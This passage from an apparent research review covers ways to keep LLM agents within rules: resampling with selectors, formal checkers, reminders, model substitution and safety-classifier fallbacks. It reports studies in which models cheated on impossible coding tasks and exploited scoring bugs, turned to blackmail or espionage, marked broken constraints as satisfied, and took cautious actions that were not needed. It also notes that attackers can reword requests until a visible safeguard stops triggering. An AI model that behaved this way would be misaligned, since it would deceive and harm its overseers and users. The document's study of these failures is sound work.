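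The prompt for the selector, the model that chooses, asks for the action most likely to make genuine progress. It doesn't ask for the most compliant one, but breaking an instruction often means failing the task. To see how behaviour changed, the researchers gave a language-model judge runs from 36 of the harder tasks and asked whether the agent had ignored explicit instructions. The table combines the results for two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

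| Agent and measure | One action per step | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon: runs that ignored instructions | 17% | 8%* | 13% |
| Qwen3.6: runs that ignored instructions | 36% | 24% | 20%* |
| K2-Horizon: attempts that passed, all tasks | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6: attempts that passed, all tasks | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The asterisks mark statistically significant changes in ignored instructions (p < 0.05). For K2-Horizon, the reduction was 9 points with four candidates but only 4 with eight, and the 4-point reduction was not significant. For Qwen3.6, the reduction was 12 points with four candidates and 16 with eight, and only the 16-point reduction was significant.

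The difference between four and eight candidates is hard to interpret because there were so few runs: the figures for K2-Horizon correspond to about 6 and 9 of 72. The researchers also compared 28 kinds of behaviour for two agents and two numbers of candidates, making 112 comparisons. If selection had no effect, about six of these would reach significance by chance. Nineteen did, 18 of them improvements, so selection evidently changed how the agents worked. The evidence for any single kind of behaviour is weaker.

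Some of K2-Horizon's improvement may also come from the choice of tasks. Bhandari and colleagues picked the 36 tasks because K2-Horizon had failed each of them at least once without selection, and then took the baseline runs from those same attempts. This makes its baseline look worse than it would in a new set of runs. The baseline for Qwen3.6 does not have this problem, because the researchers chose the tasks without looking at its results.

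A version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the judge and one of the two selectors, so it may have missed some of the same violations in both roles. Someone would have to check some of the runs, by hand or with code, to find out how often this happened.

A separate analysis compared each chosen action with a random choice from the same candidates. Because both come from the same draws, this separates the effect of selection from that of temperature, which the experiment by Alamdari and colleagues could not do. The selectors chose fewer malformed commands and more actions that edited or tested files than random selection would have. Runs also became shorter. For K2-Horizon, they fell from about 70 steps to 41 with four candidates and 34–37 with eight. An agent that takes fewer steps has fewer opportunities to break a rule, even if its violation rate per step stays the same.

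### When the selector chooses the violation

One failed run shows the danger of selecting for progress. Qwen3.6 had to merge data from three sources and write a report that used the names source_a, source_b and source_c. Six of its eight candidates had scripts that used these names, but Kimi-K3 chose one whose script used a, b and c because it would also run the script immediately. The agent later checked the report against the same wrong names, found no errors and submitted it. Without selection, Qwen3.6 had passed this task in all four attempts.

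A selector can also catch violations that the agent would miss. In another task, the agent had to divide data into folders of at most 30 items each. Three of the four unassisted attempts put 330 files into a single folder. With selection, Kimi-K3 compared two scripts and rejected the one whose main folder would have held 31 items. In both examples, a simple program could have enforced the rule by checking names or counting files, and the language model could then have chosen among the compliant candidates.

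Bhandari and colleagues derive a condition for when selection helps. Let g(n) be the average improvement in the chance of success if a perfect selector chose among n candidate actions, and let ε(n) be the part of this improvement that the real selector loses by choosing worse actions. Selection helps if the average of

g(n) − ε(n)

is positive over the situations the agent encounters. Extra candidates can only increase g(n), because a perfect selector is free to ignore them. But they can increase ε(n) as well, since the real selector has more ways to go wrong. This is one possible reason why K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight candidates than with four, although the difference could also be chance.

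### Rejecting actions with a formal check

The logic solver that checks tool calls in Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C comes much closer to being an exact checker. They tested the system on customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Their measure of conformance shows how well the agents kept to the rules, and their measure of utility shows how well they did the tasks:

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
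|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Conformance was perfect largely because the design keeps forbidden calls from reaching the database. The score also measures conformance only to the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them. If a formal rule omits an exception or misstates the policy, the solver will enforce the mistake and the score will not reflect it.

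The increase in utility is more informative, because both agents completed more of their work even though the system blocked some of their actions. This is probably because a call made in the wrong order can spoil the rest of the task, while a rejected call leaves the database unchanged and lets the agent try again.

Both models are closed, so these results needed only black-box access, unlike the version of Agent-C that regenerates parts of a call.

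Agent-C gives closed models feedback after each rejection, so it does not test resampling alone. In Vasileva's experiment, all five answers came from the same prompt, and the model often repeated its mistake. Agent-C's feedback may stop an agent from repeating a rejected call. Measuring the feedback's effect would require comparing it with resampling from the original prompt, using the same solver and the same limit on attempts.

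### Finding out which part is failing

Across these experiments, resampling fell short either because none of the candidates was good enough or because the system chose the wrong one. Drawing more samples can help only with the first problem, and only if the model sometimes gets the answer right, while the second requires a better checker.

A company can use a small labelled sample to measure how often at least one answer complies and how often the checker picks a compliant one. Suppose it draws five answers to each of 200 typical prompts and has people mark which ones comply. A single answer complies on 60% of prompts, at least one of the five complies on 75%, and the answer chosen by the checker complies on 68%. A perfect checker would add 7 points. On the remaining 25% of prompts, none of the five answers complies, and the company would probably do better to change the prompt or the model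 than to pay for a sixth draw.

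## Experiments on constraint reminders and corrective prompts

Adding text to the prompt can help where resampling fails, because it changes which answers the model is likely to write. The text can be a general rule, the particular rule at risk, or a report of an error the model has just made. Nobody appears to have compared all three on the same tasks, but reports of specific errors have produced the best results so far, and general rules the least predictable.

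### General prohibitions

Tasks with no honest solution are a good test of a general prohibition, because the model has to either cheat or report that it has failed. Anthropic gave such tasks to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results, gives these cheating rates:

| Model and type of task | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
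|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview: coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview: using a computer's graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: using a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction reduced Claude Mythos Preview's cheating by almost half in coding and by about 70% in computer use. It had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, and in computer use that model cheated more often with the instruction than without it. That increase of 7.6 percentage points could be due to chance, since it would not be statistically significant with 100 attempts per condition. Even so, a company can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

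*ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests of existing coding problems so that no honest solution can pass them. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of the tasks in one version, even though the researchers had written the prompt to minimise cheating. This rate was measured with the prompt in place, so it doesn't show how much cheating the prompt prevented. More capable models generally cheated more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

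Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain all of this behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores on the research organisation's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or changing the task setup. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. In a small replication described on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o3 cheated on one of METR's tasks in all ten runs with the ordinary prompt.

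In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to commit blackmail or corporate espionage when they faced obstacles to their goals, according to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They did so through deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. A prohibition can supply a rule that a model lacks, but if the model already has the rule and breaks it to reach a goal, the prohibition has to outweigh that goal.

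### Caution where no rule applies

A prompt can also appear to improve compliance by making the model more cautious everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Model Says Walk* (2026), using everyday requirements that the question leaves unstated. For example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Driving is right if the user wants to wash the car, because the car has to be there, but walking is right if the user only wants to buy a gift card. A model that always answers "drive" is right in the first case without taking the requirement into account.

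Li and colleagues therefore score the two versions of each question together. Let p₁ be the probability that the model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies, and p₀ the probability that it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. The model's selectivity is:

S = p₁ − p₀

For GPT-5.4, p₁ was 92% and p₀ was 31%, so its selectivity was 0.61. The ten models chose the cautious action unnecessarily in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters.

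Li and colleagues tested three prompts on each of four models, and selectivity improved in only one of the twelve planned comparisons. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 percentage points on a broader set of questions but lowered its selectivity by 0.04 on the paired questions.

The same thing could happen with a company rule. Suppose a reminder about identity checks raises the refund refusal rate from 80% to 92% for unverified customers, but also from 10% to 25% for verified customers. The violation rate falls from 20% to 8%, but selectivity, the difference between the two refusal rates, also falls, from 0.70 to 0.67. Tests of reminders should therefore include cases where the rule permits the action.

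### Rules that the model writes for the task

With a general instruction, the model still has to work out what the rule means for its current task. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model did this explicitly by writing three to five safety rules before it started, such as "do not delete protected files". *LCO* combined these rules with resampling. The system draws several candidates, a language model merges the best ones and rewrites the worst, and GPT-4o chooses the final output. If every candidate breaks the rules, the system stops.

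Wan and colleagues also tested each part alone, using agents that work with simulated software tools. GPT-4 judged how often the agents behaved unsafely:

| Condition | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| General instruction to put safety before the task | 7.0% | 16.2% |
| Self-written rules alone | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| Sampling alone | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Rules and sampling, in the test of the parts | 2.1% | 0.7% |
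| Rules and sampling, in the main comparison | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Specific rules worked no better than the general instruction on GPT-3.5 but much better on GPT-4. They lowered GPT-4's helpfulness score only slightly, from 7.57 to 7.42.

The last two rows should agree, because they describe the same method on the same models. If the lower figures are right, the combination beats either part alone, but by the higher figures GPT-4 did better with just one part. Even the lower figures are weak evidence for adding sampling to the rules on GPT-4, because they correspond to about 1 unsafe run in 144 instead of 3.

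On another task, the self-written rules helped more than sampling. An agent repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and without intervention the tweets became more toxic over time in 76% of GPT-4's runs. Sampling alone reduced this to 61%, the rules alone to 42% and the combination to 37%. For GPT-3.5, the rate was 55% without intervention, 56% with sampling, 47% with the rules and 46% with both.

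GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more than three years old when the study appeared in May 2026. A newer model might already consider these risks before acting, so writing them down could help less. With the full method, unsafe behaviour also fell from 21.5% to 4.2% on Qwen2.5-72B and from 33.1% to 6.3% on Llama 3.1 405B, but Wan and colleagues didn't test the rules separately on those models.

### Naming the rule at risk

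The monitor's warnings in *Models Recall What They Violate* named the broken constraint, but they detectably helped only one of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The study measures the knows-but-violates rate, which counts runs where the model can still reproduce at least 80% of the brief's constraints and banned moves, but a judge gives its final research proposal less than the full 4 points for respecting the constraints. The researcher asks for the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't act as a reminder.

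The table compares the monitor's warnings with a simpler reminder, in which the model had to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns:

| Model | No reminder | Going back over the brief | Monitor's warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 57.9% |

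The warnings lowered the rate for Flash-Lite by 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 44. The intervals for the other models include zero but are wide. The interval for Qwen3-235B extends from a 17-point reduction to a 21-point increase, so the warnings may have had effects that 38 runs were too few to detect.

A reminder to go back over the brief seems to have helped Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two models whose violation rates changed least with warnings. An output limit cut short many of Sonnet's final answers. Among its complete answers, the violation rate fell from 100% to 55%, although only 20 of those answers came from runs with the reminder.

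The measure can also miss partial improvements, because a model that corrects one of two problems after a warning still counts as violating. A score of 3 means the proposal stretched one constraint or handled it ambiguously, while a score of 2 means it clearly broke one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, only 8.9% of the knows-but-violates runs without reminders scored below 3. Average scores rose with warnings for three of the four models, including from 2.42 to 2.89 for Sonnet, but the researcher didn't calculate confidence intervals for these differences.

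The judges were also unreliable, recognising violations in only about a sixth of the runs where human raters found a clear one. The results depended on the judge. Without reminders, Sonnet's rate was 75.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 98.7% with GPT-5.4.

### How a model can recite a rule and break it

One brief specified a study of measles outbreaks that excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Flash-Lite set the minimum at 1,000 in its first proposal and kept it there in every later version. When the researcher asked it to reproduce the brief after the fifth turn, it correctly gave 10,000. Its final checklist then listed the minimum as 1,000 and marked the constraint as satisfied.

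Copying a rule from earlier in a conversation is different from applying it when writing something new. In this run, the model seems to have based each version on its previous proposal and so repeated its mistake. A reminder to respect the minimum population would probably not have helped, because the proposal was already marked as compliant in the checklist. Telling the model that the proposal used 1,000 where the brief required 10,000 would have identified the change to make.

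Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the violations, because the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The user's requests to make the idea more novel or add another component may have conflicted with the constraints, since such changes make it harder to stay within a resource limit. Models broke resource limits in 19.8% of checks and prohibitions in 2.5%. The researcher leaves open whether the models prioritized the latest request, tried to produce an impressive proposal or did something else.

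Asking the models to check their own work did not catch these mistakes. Five commercial models departed from a constraint in 282 cases. They included the constraint in their final checklist in 229 of these cases, marked it as satisfied in 223, and never flagged a violation. Self-correction likewise made no difference for one of the three models in Vasileva's benchmark. The instruction to double-check in Alamdari and colleagues' reminder may therefore add little, although it applies to a single action rather than a long proposal.

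The warnings may also have come too late. When a judge scored Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, 42% of runs had already departed from a constraint after the first turn, before any warning could arrive. The share was 79% after the second turn and 87% after the fifth. To prevent the mistake about counties, a monitor would have had to predict that the model was about to write the wrong number.

### Withdrawn rules

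Reminders that stay in the conversation can cause errors when the rules change. Zhu (2026) tested this in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* using scripted conversations about 67 short Python problems. The user required several extra functions in the code, such as one called "audit_log", and later withdrew one of these requirements. Zhu counted a relapse if the model's code still contained the withdrawn function.

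When unrelated turns came between the requirements and the withdrawal, the small model Qwen3-8B relapsed in 1.1% of runs with two requirements, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models never relapsed in about 600 runs each, so the problem may be limited to small models, which companies often choose for routine work because they are cheap.

Zhu compared several texts that a system could add before Qwen3-8B wrote its code:

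| Added text | Runs with a relapse |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | 14.0% |
| A sentence noting that the user had withdrawn the rule | 8.7% |
| A sentence giving a positive replacement for the rule | 4.7% |
| All the rules still in force, rewritten as one list | 0% |

The irrelevant sentence served as a placebo and made no detectable difference, so the content of the other notes must have mattered, not just the extra text. The evidence for the withdrawal note is modest. Its advantage over no note was significant in Zhu's main test (p = 0.041) but not in a stricter one (p = 0.083).

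The list of current rules, which works like a residual formula, eliminated every observed relapse, but it also raised the share of outputs that the checker could not read as code from 0.2% to 6.0% and lowered the average task score by 3.4 percentage points. For a rule that rarely changes, a single sentence may be better.

### Retries and the repair ladder

Zhu also compared listing the current rules with retrying, giving each method the same limit of 4,000 tokens and three attempts. One retry system had no record of the withdrawals, so it could not detect relapses, and 25.0% of its final outputs contained one. A second system detected each relapse and reported it to the model before the next attempt, which reduced the rate to 2.5%. Listing the current rules before the first attempt reduced it to zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from detecting the error and telling the model about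 it.

For rules that the model still broke, Zhu built a ladder of repairs:

- repeat the rule at the end of the prompt
- rewrite the rule as a command
- add a short example that passes the rule's checker
- write the opening words of the answer for the model
- try again with a report of the violation

The full system tests the rule again after a repair. It keeps changes that raise compliance by at least 20 percentage points and undoes changes that harm compliance with other rules.

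Matching the repair to the type of violation did not improve the final pass rate, which was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% when the system always repeated the rule at the end of the prompt and 91.0% when it retried with an error report. All three versions started from the list of current rules, and the confidence interval rules out a gain over retries of 1.3 points or more. Retries had left few failures to repair, so matching repairs to violations could still be useful on harder tasks. For a company, the simple retry is the better first choice.

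### Reports of the actual error

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested detailed error reports on a coding agent based on GPT-5.2. Many software projects now include an instruction file for agents, with rules about commands, coding style and program structure. ContextCov uses language models to turn most of these rules into code that checks the agent's work. If the agent tries to run a forbidden command, the system blocks the command and returns the rule and a suggested alternative. If the agent writes forbidden code, the report gives the file and line.

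The agent worked on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite. In one condition it had only the instruction file. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 compared the agent's changes with the file and wrote a critique. In the third, the agent received ContextCov's reports. Both kinds of feedback could continue for up to five rounds. The last column, calculated from Sharma's counts, gives the share of problems that the agent solved without breaking a rule:

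| Condition | Final changes with no violation | Problems solved | Solved with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 36.7% |
| Model-written critique | 50.3% | 52.3% | 28.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 52.0% |

ContextCov reduced the share of final changes with a violation from 33.0% with the instruction file alone to 11.7%. Some of this came from enforcement rather than better instructions, because the agent could not run a blocked command even if it ignored the message. All of the remaining violations were in the code the agent wrote. A test that returned the same messages without blocking anything would separate the effect of the messages from the effect of enforcement.

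The compliance scores are also biased in ContextCov's favour, because the same checks guided its agent and scored all three conditions. Human reviewers agreed with only 83% of 384 sampled violations that the checks had flagged in existing code. The number of problems solved is more independent evidence, since the benchmark's own tests determine it. On this measure, ContextCov's 4.3-point lead over the instruction file alone was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

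### Why the critique did worse

Sharma suggests that the critique introduced more problems than it corrected. The agent often failed to resolve the same complaint over several rounds, and 28% of runs with critiques used all five rounds, compared with 10% for ContextCov. Each extra round of editing gives the agent another chance to break a rule that the critique doesn't mention.

The critic and the checks also seem to have flagged different things. The critic flagged nothing in 29.2% of the changes made with only the instruction file and 30.1% of those made with ContextCov, although the checks rated the two groups very differently. That share rose to 50.3% for changes made in response to the critic's own comments, but the agent solved no more problems. The agent may have learned to satisfy the critic's style preferences instead of the project's rules.

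However, the 50.3% compliance rate may be an error. Sharma reports identical results for the critique condition under ContextCov's checks and under the critic's own judgement: 151 of 300 changes without a violation, and an average of 1.01 violations. This agreement is unlikely between two methods that disagree so much about the other conditions. The critic's figures may have been entered in both places by mistake. If so, the real compliance rate with critiques could be above or below 67.0%, and the 28.3% in the last column would be unreliable too. The results would still show that critiques didn't help the agent solve more problems.

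### When a reminder is likely to help

Before building a monitor, a company can ask the model to state the rule in situations where the model tends to break it. If the model omits the rule or gives an old version, the prompt is probably too long or contradictory, and a short reminder of the current rule may be enough. If the model states the rule correctly, as Flash-Lite did with the 10,000 residents, the corrective message should instead identify the mistake and the change required.

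For the delivery agent, that change is to drive back for package 2. If the road back were closed, the agent could not both comply and finish, even with a reminder. It would need permission to stop and report the problem, which is also the only honest thing to do on the impossible coding tasks.

The company should compare the reminder with neutral text of the same length in the same position, as Zhu does when measuring the effect of a rule:

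effect = compliance with the reminder − compliance with the neutral text

If the agent complies in 12 of 20 draws with neutral text and 18 of 20 with the reminder, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points, but with so few draws the true effect could be much smaller. If the effect stays near zero even though the model can state the rule and has a permitted way to finish the task, better wording is unlikely to solve the problem. The company would then have to block the action or give the step to another model.

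## Model substitution: differences between models and fallbacks in deployed products

A company that gives a risky step to another model needs one that complies where the first model doesn't. This seems worth trying, because models differ greatly in how well they satisfy constraints on average. But most published comparisons don't show whether the second model succeeds on the cases where the first fails. Vendors' own automatic model fallbacks mostly serve a different purpose.

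### How far models differ on the same problems

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems written in ordinary language, such as assigning nurses to shifts or jobs to machines. Code then checked each schedule against the problem's hard constraints. These constraints, such as a delivery truck's capacity, are part of the task rather than company policy.

The table gives the share of problems for which each model produced a valid schedule, and the median number of violations per assignment (one entry in the schedule). The violation figures come from a subset of 470 problems in their plainest wording.

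| Model | Valid schedules | Median violations per assignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.9% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 29.5% | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 25.0% | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 24.3% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 14.3% | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.8% | 0.132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.9% | 0.074 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 0.214 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.5% | 0.272 |
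| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.3% | 0.240 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.9% | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.143 |

The last column is not a percentage, because one assignment can break several constraints. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically broke about one constraint for every three assignments. Claude Opus 4.6 broke about one for every 14, but fewer than a tenth of its schedules were valid, because a single violation invalidates the whole schedule. A model can lower its violation count by leaving assignments out, so Sharma and Sharma read this measure alongside the share of required assignments it produced.

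GPT-5.5 produced 15 times as many valid schedules as GPT-5.4. However, the models generally ran at their default settings, and Sharma and Sharma note that more reasoning might change the results. A company using GPT-5.4 could try increasing its reasoning before changing models. On the 470-problem subset, GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 84.0% of the problems in plain wording but 61.5% when the researchers varied the theme, phrasing and order of the constraints.

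The best model also depends on the kind of problem:

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop scheduling, hard (80) | 100% | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Project scheduling with several modes, hard (100) | 31% | 15% | 21% | 0% |
| Nurse rostering, NSPLib collection, medium (27) | 85.2% | 92.6% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Nurse rostering, INRC collection, hard (18) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

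In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced three valid schedules and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three successes could easily be luck, but a company that chose its substitute by overall ranking would have missed them.

### Whether the substitute succeeds where the first model fails

Suppose that the first model breaks a rule in 20% of cases. The substitute's average violation rate leaves a wide range of possibilities for what it will do in those cases:

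| Overlap between the two models' violations | Substitute's rate in those cases, if it violates 5% overall | If it violates 20% overall |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 25% | 100% |
| What chance would produce | 5% | 20% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A substitute that is no better on average could therefore correct every violation or none of them. This rate is the s in the substitution formula, and measuring it requires both models' results on the same cases.

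SCHEDBench's totals show whether one model succeeds where another fails only when one of them solves every problem or none. GPT-5.5 solved all 80 hard job-shop problems, so it must have succeeded wherever another model failed. On the hard project-scheduling problems, GPT-5.5 solved 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 21, but anywhere from none to all of those 21 could be among the 31. Sharma and Sharma pair results across different wordings of the same problem, but not across models.

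Paired results from other kinds of task show a lot of overlap. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their patterns of right and wrong answers. If two models both fail at rate v, and their failures have correlation r, the second model fails on this share of the first one's failures:

s = v + r × (1 − v)

If v is 20%, the correlations in *The ORCA Benchmark* would put s between 50% and 72%, compared with 20% if the failures were independent. Substitution would then lower the failure rate from 20% to only 10% to 14%, even with a perfect monitor.

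*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found similar overlap in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions, so the models tended to err in the same direction. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, the deviations from its average error were almost uncorrelated. More draws therefore cancel the random part of a model's error but leave the systematic part, much of which another model will often share.

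A substitute from a different developer may share fewer of the original model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. This measure doesn't capture how often the second model errs, so it can't supply a value for s. Among the 15 small models, those from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the others.

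None of these three studies tested agents under company rules, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. A company can measure it by collecting cases in which its current model breaks a rule and running the candidate model on them. If the candidate breaks the rule in 60 of 100 such cases, s is about 60%, even if the candidate performs well on average.

### Switching in mid-conversation

A substitute usually takes over a conversation that another model began, and the switch itself can cause problems. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every ordered pair of nine models, with one model handling the earlier turns and another the final turn. It used 200 conversations each from CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, the user adds instructions over three turns, and the final score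 counts only conversations that meet the strict standard for every instruction.

The effect depended on which model came first, so a switch from model A to model B could hurt performance while the reverse switch was harmless or even helpful. In Multi-IF, the switches mainly affected how well models kept to the required format and tracked accumulated instructions, both of which a substitute must do to follow rules set earlier. Results changed a lot in CoQA when other models took over from GPT-5-nano, and in Multi-IF when GPT-5-nano took over from them.

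Switches between versions of GPT-5 had almost no effect. A fallback model from the same family is therefore probably less disruptive, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that it is also more likely to repeat the original model's mistake. The switching study can't show which effect matters more, because the switch happened whether or not the first model had made a mistake.

### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

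Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking and biology. In Fable 5, separate classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests go to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

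Anthropic reported that the fallback triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist triggered a switch the day after the launch by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" The same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

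The 5% figure doesn't measure how many of the switches were false alarms. Suppose 4% of sessions trigger the fallback and one session in a thousand involves a real attempt at misuse. Even if the classifiers caught every attempt, 97.5% of the switches would affect harmless users. But many of these switches would be deliberate, including some for honest biologists, because Anthropic doubted that blocking a narrow set of biology requests was enough and chose to redirect most of them.

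When a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request if the reason is biology, distillation or the development of competing models. It cites low false-alarm rates in these categories, as of September 2026, as a reason. It doesn't charge in the other categories, including cybersecurity, which suggests that false alarms are more common there. If the classifier interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the part already written. The substitute's answer is charged separately at the substitute's rates.

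### What happens after the switch

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. A company that uses Fable 5 through the API receives a refusal with a reason and has to set up any fallback itself. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, such a company can either accept a recommended substitute for each type of request or choose up to three substitutes itself.

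The substitute then usually continues the conversation. In the apps, Opus 4.8 stays selected until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. On the API, later requests that allow fallback go straight to the substitute for about an hour, which avoids the repeated switching that could trap the delivery agent in a loop. Opus 4.8 can take over for a long time because it receives the user's whole request, unlike the rules-only substitute that Alamdari and colleagues tested.

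The substitute doesn't receive everything, though. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, Opus 4.8 sees the text written so far but not the unfinished tool calls. If the answer wasn't being streamed, Opus starts again without the partial text. Some newer models also write private reasoning that other models can't read. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the interface drops this reasoning when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to any model except its restricted twin, Mythos 5.2. If an agent had worked out privately why package 2 must come first, its successor would have to work that out again.

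### Later models and OpenAI's rerouting

Anthropic has since put classifiers of this kind in Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For Fable 5 and 5.1, the substitute now depends on the subject. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract a model's private reasoning have no recommended substitute on the API, so the refusal stands. Opus also has its own safeguards and may refuse a request forwarded from Fable.

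OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. When automated systems suspect a cybersecurity risk, they may reroute the request to the older GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI predicts that this will affect a very small portion of traffic and warns that legitimate security work can trigger it by mistake. OpenAI offers people doing such work a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that lets them continue without disruption. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide, describes a banner telling users that their conversations have several flags and that responses may take longer.

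### Limiting users and correcting a model

Alamdari and colleagues used substitution for a different problem. Their users want something harmless, such as a delivery, but the agent may break a rule while doing it. With Fable 5, the danger is that the model will do what a malicious user asks. Switching to a weaker model reduces that danger because the weaker model is less able to do the task, but it isn't necessarily more likely to follow the rules when making a delivery.

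Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers Anthropic's fallback, so it won't enforce a company's own rules. An agent that delivered package 1 too early would carry on uninterrupted. Switching to Opus 4.8 might not improve rule-following anyway. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour such as deception was about as rare in Mythos 5 as in Opus 4.8. A company that wants to replace a model because it breaks rules has to build its own trigger and find its own substitute.

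It is unclear whether any firm has published violation rates for a deployed product with and without its fallback. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't include this comparison. In its cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 made no progress, but Anthropic ran them with the fallback switched off, so flagged requests got no answer. The tests are good evidence that the classifiers detect such requests, but they don't measure what a user can get from Opus 4.8 after a request is flagged.

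In its system card, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic (2026) reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity evaluations because the classifiers switch it to that model. This suggests that the fallback limits hacking ability as intended. Measuring how often it prevents harmful answers would require sending the same requests to Mythos 5, Fable 5 with fallback and Opus 4.8, then checking all the answers.

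### Hidden and visible safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that users couldn't see. When a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, Anthropic planned to lower the quality of the answer without telling the user. The safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it was running, rather than substituting another model. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

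Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and others feared that it would stop academics from testing the model properly. Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a post on the forum Hacker News, quotes Anthropic's explanation to developers of why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. It argued that a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, which allowed a quick launch with very few false alarms. An attacker who sees every switch can indeed keep rewording a request until no switch occurs.

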